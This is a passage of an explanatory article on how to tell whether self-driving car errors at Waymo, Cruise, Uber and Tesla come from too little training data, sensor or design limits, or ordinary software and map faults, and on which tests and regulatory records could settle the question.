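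A real improvement after March would count against a structural limit in the sensors, provided the cars kept the same sensors and Waymo did not simply keep them away from school buses. The summer holidays explain part of the drop in reported incidents. The record supports one ordinary fault as the cause of the 12 traced citations and another as the cause of the January 12 incident. A learning shortfall is a plausible but unproven cause of some of the other incidents.

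### Narrower faults at Waymo, Cruise and Uber

Several older cases had more specific causes. The table is based on the companies' recall filings and public statements and, for Uber, the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash.

| Error | Stated cause | Repair | Diagnosis the record supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix, December 2023 | A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and the software mispredicted its path | Software update | Learning shortfall or ordinary fault |
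| A Waymo car hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley, May 2024 | The software gave the pole a low damage score, and the map lacked the alley's hard edge | Corrected score and map | Ordinary fault |
| Waymo cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times between 2022 and late 2024 | Not explained in detail | New software release | Learning shortfall or ordinary fault |
| A Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco, March 2023 | The software predicted the rear section's movement from the front section | Software update within days | Probably an ordinary fault |
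| An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, March 2018 | Several design choices, described below | Changes to tracking, prediction and braking | Ordinary faults |

The two Waymo cars hit the towed pickup within minutes of each other, so the same unusual sight evidently produced the same wrong prediction twice. If the prediction came from a trained network, training it on more examples of odd towing arrangements might have fixed the error. A programmer could also have added a rule that a towed vehicle follows the truck pulling it. Waymo doesn't say in its public account which fix it used.

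The collisions with gates and chains went on for about two years, which makes a single bad map entry an unlikely cause. Thin chains are hard to detect, so it was reasonable to suspect a sensor limit, but Waymo's remedy was new software for the same cars. If the software worked, the sensors were already recording enough data for the cars to avoid the collisions.

The sensors on Uber's car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the history of her movement and had to predict her path afresh. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software finally detected the danger, a built-in delay meant to avoid needless stops held back braking for a second, and the human supervisor was looking at her phone.

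Training on more pictures of people pushing bicycles might have steadied the classification, but it would not have removed the delay or the rule that discarded her tracking history, so ordinary faults are the better diagnosis. Uber later ran revised software on the sensor data from the crash and told investigators that it would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is much stronger evidence than a period of driving without a repeat of the error, because only the software changed and the input stayed the same. If Uber's result is right, it rules out a sensor limit for that crash.

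When a situation is rare, a period without the error is weak evidence that the repair worked. A repaired Waymo might not encounter another pickup towed backwards for years. Cruise had only about seven months to show that its bus repair had worked before it suspended driverless service over a different crash, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

### Keeping the car away from the problem

Errors can also become rarer because a company stops sending its cars where they happen. In 2026, according to its filing with NHTSA, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. As an interim repair, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. It was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

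Another recall that year concerned cars that entered closed construction zones on freeways and kept driving at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed software to detect and avoid such zones.

These restrictions may well protect passengers, but a drop in incidents would not show whether the software had improved. A fair test of the final remedy would compare the error rate per flooded road or closed freeway encountered before the restrictions with the rate after Waymo lifts them.

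### Red lights and wrong lanes at Tesla

Tesla's errors at intersections have continued through several redesigns. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of traffic-law violations by FSD, citing 58 reports. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* also mentions this total. Of these reports, 25 concern red lights and 22 concern cars that entered opposing lanes or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. The other 11 concern turn-lane errors similar to what happened on Maurer's ride in Austin.

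Tesla had tried to repair one of these errors before. In February 2023 it recalled about 363,000 cars with FSD Beta and sent them new software, partly because they might drive straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane. In 2024, version 12 replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written city-driving code with a single neural network, according to Tesla's release notes. Some of NHTSA's reports may predate that change. But customers' cars were still choosing wrong lanes in July 2025, when version 13 was current.

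This history shows that the 2023 repair did not eliminate the error, though the error may have become less common. If wrong-lane errors fell from 10 to 2 per 10,000 junctions while the fleet drove ten times as far, drivers would have twice as many errors to complain about. FSD mileage has grown so fast that the number of complaints is a very poor guide to the error rate.

The cause may also have changed between versions. A car running version 11 could have gone straight from a turn-only lane because of a badly written rule, and a car running version 13 because its network had seen too few such lanes. Both would appear in NHTSA's files as the same kind of violation. The second error would then not show that Tesla had failed to repair the first, and it would be misleading to count the years between them as time spent failing to fix a single fault.

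The error's return would be more informative if Tesla published error rates and they had stayed flat through all these versions. A flat rate would make network size and the old hand-written code less likely causes, since both had changed, and would make anything the versions shared a more likely one. But they shared several things, including camera views, map data and human drivers to copy, and each would point to a different diagnosis. Someone would still have to vary them one at a time to identify the cause.

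The complaints about red lights probably have more than one cause too. Some drivers said that the car failed to stay stopped until the light changed, and others said that it did not detect or display the signal correctly. If the screen shows a red light and the car drives through anyway, the system more likely failed at choosing the action than at detecting the signal. This evidence is not conclusive, however, because an end-to-end network may not use the displayed signal when it controls the car.

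### A patch for one junction

A repair may cover only the place where people noticed the error, as with Tesla's update for the intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where several cars had made mistakes at red lights. If cars then obey red lights in Joppa but run them at a similar junction elsewhere, the wider error never went away, and we learn nothing new about the cause from its "return". Waymo's correction to the map of a Phoenix alley is also limited to one place, although the new damage score for poles should help everywhere.

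Choosing the worst places to repair also makes a patch look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 junctions all have the same true rate of one error a year. By luck alone, about 19 of them will have four or more errors in a given year, and those 19 will average 4.2. If the company patches them and the patch does nothing, they will average one error each the following year, which will look like a 76% improvement. Comparing them with unpatched junctions that had equally bad years would show about the same drop in both groups.

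### Luck in training

Retraining can also change a network's errors by chance. A network usually starts with random parameters and sees its training examples in a random order, both determined by a number called the random seed. Codevilla and colleagues compared two networks trained on the same ten hours of CARLA driving, with only the seed changed. In dense traffic in a new town, one network had more collisions and was more prone to hitting the vehicle ahead. The other completed more trips but often stopped when there was no hazard, and ran out of time more often.

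If a company released the first network and then the second, it could believe that it had repaired a braking fault, but its customers would start complaining about needless stops. Neither the apparent repair nor the needless stops would have anything to do with the training data.

Codevilla and colleagues also trained the same design 12 times. They report how much the success rate varied between the runs:

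| Test | Trained from scratch | Started from a network trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Empty roads | 23% | 4% |
| Regular traffic | 26% | 12% |
| Dense traffic | 42% | 38% |

It is unclear what these percentages measure. The study's table lists them as variance, but its text gives 42% as the most the success rate can change. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For a success rate between 0 and 1, it can't be much above 0.25, even when estimated from 12 runs, so 42% can't be a variance in that sense.

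The figures could be variances in squared percentage points, in which case 38 means a standard deviation of about 6 points. They could also be gaps between the best and worst runs, or standard deviations as a share of the average success rate. In that last case, if the average success rate is about 25%, a figure of 38% means a standard deviation of 9 or 10 points.

Even a standard deviation of 6 points would make single comparisons unreliable. Two networks trained on the same data would differ by 9 points or more about 30% of the time. Production systems train on far more data and may vary much less, but we can't tell from the study. Suppose Tesla added examples of turn-only lanes, retrained once and saw fewer wrong-lane errors. To credit the examples, its engineers would have to train several networks with them and several without, and find that the two groups differed by more than the networks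 within each group did.

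## Which tests would settle the question, and who can run them?

Training many networks to check one repair takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to try easier tests first. The table lists the tests in that order for a single error, such as when Maurer's car left a left-turn lane and entered a lane for oncoming traffic, and gives the result that each diagnosis predicts.

| Test | Learning shortfall | Structural limit | Ordinary fault |
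|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the error | Recurs in unfamiliar kinds of scene, at many places | Recurs wherever a certain condition holds, such as glare | Often recurs only at one place, in one release or with one setting |
| 2. Check the logs | Route, map and settings correct, no remote commands | Route, map and settings correct, no remote commands | A wrong instruction, entry or command before the error |
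| 3. Show the sensor data to people and to a larger network | People choose correctly; the larger network may need more examples | Both fail if the sensors are the limit; both can succeed if the car's own network is too small | Both choose correctly once they have the right route |
| 4. Look inside the network | Weak or late signals in unfamiliar scenes | Information missing from the start, or present early and then lost | A sensible plan for a wrong instruction |
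| 5. Add relevant data in three or more doses | Error keeps falling, on unseen variants too, fast enough to reach the target | Error levels off above the target or falls too slowly | Little or no change |
| 6. Change network size, training method and sensors, one at a time | The target is within reach without these changes | Error drops when the limiting part changes | Little or no change |

### Reproducing the error and reading the logs

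Engineers first try to reproduce the error with the same software version, either by driving the car through the junction repeatedly or by feeding the recorded sensor data back into the software. Replay takes little effort, but it is reliable only until the software chooses a different action from the one recorded. After that, the recording no longer matches where the car would have been. Failing to reproduce the error proves little, since forty clean passes are still consistent with an error on up to 7% of passes, at 95% confidence.

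If the error recurs, engineers can vary the traffic, light, approach speed and junction. An error at only one junction suggests a bad map entry or rule. If it appears at many junctions with the same layout, the network is a more likely cause.

For the Austin error, the logs should show when the route instruction changed and whether anyone sent the car a command. A change just before the steering wheel wobbled could have caused the error, but a later one may only have been the navigation system rerouting. To check, engineers could replay the recording with the instruction fixed at "left". If the planned path then stayed left, the fault would be an ordinary one and they could skip the remaining tests. They also need to rule out human operators early, because remote staff were driving in at least two of Tesla's Austin crashes, as Engadget reported.

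### Could a person or a larger network have chosen correctly?

The next test checks whether the sensors recorded enough for any software to avoid the error. Human judges should get the same camera views, speed and route as the software, in clips that stop when the car had to commit to a path. Engineers should include junctions where going straight is correct, so that judges can't score well by always answering "left". With two possible answers, someone guessing on 20 clips would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

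If the judges do well, the recordings contained enough information. If they do badly, the sensors may still have been good enough, because a network can use details in the raw camera measurements that people can't see on a screen.

A larger network in a data centre can help show whether the sensors or the onboard computer caused an error, since it doesn't have to fit in the car or run in real time. It should be trained on plenty of relevant driving, because Naumann and colleagues found that larger networks gained most when data was plentiful. If it chooses correctly from the same recordings, the sensors were good enough, but if it fails where people succeed, its training data may have included too few turn-only lanes.

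### Looking inside the network

Engineers can then look for where the car's own network went wrong. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a particular fact from the network's internal numbers without changing the network. In the June 2026 study that linked reinforcement learning to lower collision rates, Jeon and colleagues used probes to connect a network's predictions about other vehicles to its planned path.

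They probed three models. Two were small networks that they trained themselves, one by imitation on 100 to 80,000 scenes and one by reinforcement learning on 100 to 10,000. The third was SMART, a published model that learns from recordings to predict the paths of many vehicles at once. All three received positions and map data instead of camera images.

Jeon and colleagues divided the area around the car into 64 squares. They trained one set of probes to read from the network which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later, and another set to read the car's own future square, which served as its plan. They also trained similar probes on the raw input. Any advantage the network's probes had over these showed what the network itself had computed.

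The imitation network's predictions of other vehicles improved with more data up to about 10,000 scenes, then levelled off. They remained poor, scoring below 10% on a measure that weights rare and common squares equally. They improved most for vehicles with simple movements, such as driving straight, and much less for turning vehicles. The reinforcement-learning network predicted better, but its advantage over the raw input shrank as its training data grew.

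More data also strengthened the signals about the car's own plan and helped the networks ignore distant vehicles, but it did not help them single out the nearby vehicles that were getting closer. Before a collision, the imitation network's signal for the other vehicle became clear only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash.

Jeon and colleagues also found that the self-driving cars left the road more often when all other vehicles were removed from some scenes, even though this should have made driving easier. This suggests causal confusion, in which the networks used other cars as a guide to where the road goes. The effect weakened as the training data grew, so at least part of it was a learning shortfall.

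To test whether predictions influence the plan, the researchers edited the network's internal signal for one vehicle to represent it heading somewhere else. Some edits put the vehicle's predicted path in the self-driving car's way, and others corrected a wrong prediction. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation network, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning network and 40 of 64 for SMART. These totals include only 34 corrections across the three models, so there is less evidence that better predictions repair a plan than that predictions affect it.

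Probing has limits as a way of finding the cause of an error:

- A probe can find information that the network never uses. The edits address this, but they changed a plan that another probe had read, which doesn't show that the car would have driven more safely.
- A probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.
- Each square in the near-collision analysis was 12.5 metres wide, or about three lanes. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that such a grid is coarse, and it could not show whether a network had confused two neighbouring lanes.

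Even a perfect probe would show only where an error arises, not why. A network might detect a dangerous vehicle too late because its training data included too few near-collisions or because the network was too small. For the Austin error, engineers could probe the network for the direction of each lane and the manoeuvre the route required. If it represented both correctly and the plan still alternated, they would know to investigate the planning stage, but they would still have to retrain the network to find out why that stage failed.

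### Adding data in measured doses

Zheng and colleagues showed how to run the retraining test by adding examples of two rare scenes while keeping the total amount of data fixed. A test of the Austin error should also let the network drive through junctions that differ from the training examples in layout, markings, weather and city, because otherwise it could pass by memorising a few junctions.

It takes at least three doses of added training examples to see whether the error keeps falling. Suppose a network enters the wrong lane at 8% of difficult test junctions after training on 1,000 added examples, 4% after 4,000 and 2% after 16,000. Each fourfold increase halves the error. If the trend continued, reaching a target of 0.1% would take 400 times the largest dose, or 6.4 million examples. The error would then be a learning shortfall for a company that could gather 10 million examples but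 a structural limit for one that could gather only 1 million, even though it never stopped falling as examples were added.

If the largest dose had left the error at 3.9%, a floor would be more likely. But luck in training could also produce that result, so engineers should train several networks at each dose. Five networks at each of four doses, including zero, would mean 20 training runs. A company might use a smaller network to save money, but that network could have a floor that the full-size one doesn't.

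### Changing one part at a time

If the error levels off, engineers can keep the data fixed and try a larger network, then return to the original size and try another training method. Testing a sensor takes longer because someone has to record new driving with it. For a fair comparison, engineers would fit lidar to a group of test cars and train two networks on the same trips, one with the lidar data and one without.

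Changing one part may help only if another part changes too. For example, a larger network may do no better until it also has more training data. If no change helps on its own, engineers should try pairs of changes before they conclude that none of these parts was the limit.

### What one failed repair is worth

Few companies will run every test, so people often have to judge from one attempted repair. Bayes' rule gives a way to do this. Suppose engineers have ruled out ordinary faults, and a learning shortfall and a structural limit seem equally likely. They train the network on more turn-only lanes, but it still fails on unseen variants. Suppose also that such a failure has a probability of 0.2 under a learning shortfall and 0.7 under a structural limit. (All the probabilities in this example are illustrative.) The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of these probabilities:

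odds of a structural limit = (1/1) × (0.7/0.2) = 3.5 to 1

A structural limit now has a probability of about 78%, which is a substantial change but far from proof.

A failed repair is weaker evidence of a structural limit if the added data was poorly chosen. If all the new examples came from sunny days in one city, the repair might well fail elsewhere even under a learning shortfall. Raising the probability of failure under a learning shortfall from 0.2 to 0.6 reduces the odds of a structural limit to 0.7/0.6, or about 1.2 to 1, which is a probability of 54%. An outsider who thinks the data is as likely to be bad as good should use the average of 0.2 and 0.6, which gives odds of 1.75 to 1. Companies rarely publish what they added, so outsiders should usually draw weaker conclusions from a failed repair than the engineers can.

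The same method shows why the logs come first. Suppose nobody has ruled out an ordinary fault, all three explanations are equally likely at first, and adding data would fail to fix an ordinary fault 95% of the time. If adding data then fails to fix the errors, an ordinary fault is the most likely explanation at 51%, followed by a structural limit at 38% and a learning shortfall at 11%.

### Who can run the tests

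Only the developer of a commercial system can run all the tests on it, because only the developer has the network, the training data and the means to retrain. University researchers can run most of the tests on networks they build themselves, as Jeon and colleagues did, but their results may not apply to Tesla's or Waymo's networks.

Outsiders with a customer's car and a test track can reproduce errors, vary the conditions and repeat the test after each update. They can also compare cars with different hardware, and mount their own cameras to show human judges roughly what the car's cameras captured. But a private track may be missing from the car's map, and the navigation system may offer no route across it. If they are studying a wrong-lane error, this could remove the cause they are looking for. Outsiders also can't buy a robotaxi, so for the driverless service they depend mainly on rides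 and videos.

Their evidence can still get a regulator's attention. A petition with three video links led NHTSA to open its review of school-zone speeding 16 days after receiving it, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

A regulator can demand evidence that outsiders can't get. NHTSA opened an investigation of traffic violations by FSD in response to owner complaints, crash reports and media reports, and the investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). In December 2025 the agency asked Tesla for information to help it assess how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

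*Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that Tesla received a five-week extension, to February 23, to answer investigators' questions. The extension covered only some of the answers, and the rest were still due on January 19 (NHTSA, 2026). But the last deadline came four and a half months after the investigation opened, long enough for Tesla to have changed the software.

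Regulators can also ask for records of a developer's experiments. In its separate investigation of crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA demanded the test records and underlying data related to Tesla's "Radar Saves Us" document, according to 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). If Tesla compared cars with and without radar, those records could come close to a sensor test, but NHTSA would still depend on Tesla having run the right comparison.

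### What the rules make available in 2026

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires reports only for crashes, so it would not have required one for Maurer's ride, in which the car hit nothing and caused no crash. The agency can still investigate other incidents, according to the order. Reports are due within five days for the most serious crashes and by the middle of the following month for less serious ones involving automated driving systems.

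The public can download these reports as spreadsheets, which give the month, the type of road and what the car hit. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the written description and whether the car was operating within its intended conditions. According to NHTSA, a company must update a serious crash report if it receives important new information, but it doesn't have to look for more. The spreadsheets help outsiders find errors worth testing, but they don't include the video or logs needed for the tests.

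A company that fails to report properly faces a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single violation would take more than 13 years to reach that maximum, so the fine alone puts little pressure on a large company. NHTSA can also refer the case to the Justice Department, which can sue to compel an answer.

The reporting system looks likely to continue. In May 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years, calling them a primary source of information about possible defects (Roach, *Supporting Statements Part A*, 2026). The US transport department's September strategy also keeps crash reporting and defect investigations (Mondaq, *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*, 2026).

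Other sources of evidence will take longer or may never arrive. In June NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme on the safety, transparency and evaluation of automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Haling's *NHTSA Vehicle Recorder Rule Highlights Crash Data Protocols* (2026) reports that new cars will have to record more data from before a crash. This requirement phases in from September 2028, and most manufacturers won't have to meet it in every new car with a recorder until September 2031. The recorders store measurements such as speed and braking, which can't show what the cameras captured.

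European authorities get access earlier than American ones because they must approve a type of vehicle before its manufacturer can sell it, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. For fully automated vehicles, EU Regulation 2022/1426 provides for an audit of the manufacturer's safety analysis, tests on tracks and roads, and reports once the vehicles are in service. UN Regulation 171, which covers supervised systems that steer and control speed, also includes testing and later reporting. Most of this evidence goes to the authorities and is not made public. Neither regulation requires a manufacturer to retrain its network on measured amounts of data, so approval can show that a system passed certain tests but not why an earlier version failed.

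### When the developer changes the design

These tests work only if they limit what developers can change. If any change is allowed, no failure could ever count as a structural limit, and no one could test the claim that more data will fix an error. Developers can object that the tests don't matter, because they can always change the design and call the error solved. That may be true for passengers, who care whether the car drives safely.

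The solution is to fix four things before the test. For the invented turn-lane example, they might be:

- Design: the current cameras, onboard computer, network size and training method.
- Target rate: errors at no more than 0.1% of a set of difficult junctions.
- Data budget: 1 million added examples.
- Deadline: twelve months.

The error was a learning shortfall if the company met the target on these terms, and a structural limit of that design if it missed. If a larger network trained on the same data then reached the target, the company would have fixed the error and shown that the limit came from the network's size. Changing the design after the test is useful, as long as nobody revises the earlier result.

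The right terms for a test depend on who is asking. The owner of an older Tesla would hold its cameras and computer constant, while an investor might hold only the cameras constant. Sceptics can also abuse the terms by allowing so little data that almost any error looks structural. Musk's estimate of 10 billion miles makes it too easy to blame errors on a lack of data, because it came without a fixed design, a measurable target rate or a deadline.

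US regulators haven't yet set a target rate. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Until such standards exist, the developer and its critics would have to agree on a rate themselves.

The tests would also need someone independent to keep the test junctions secret, because a company that knew them could train on them. That person would also have to count every attempt, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If each new version had a 10% chance of passing by luck, a company that tried ten versions would have about a 65% chance of passing at least once.
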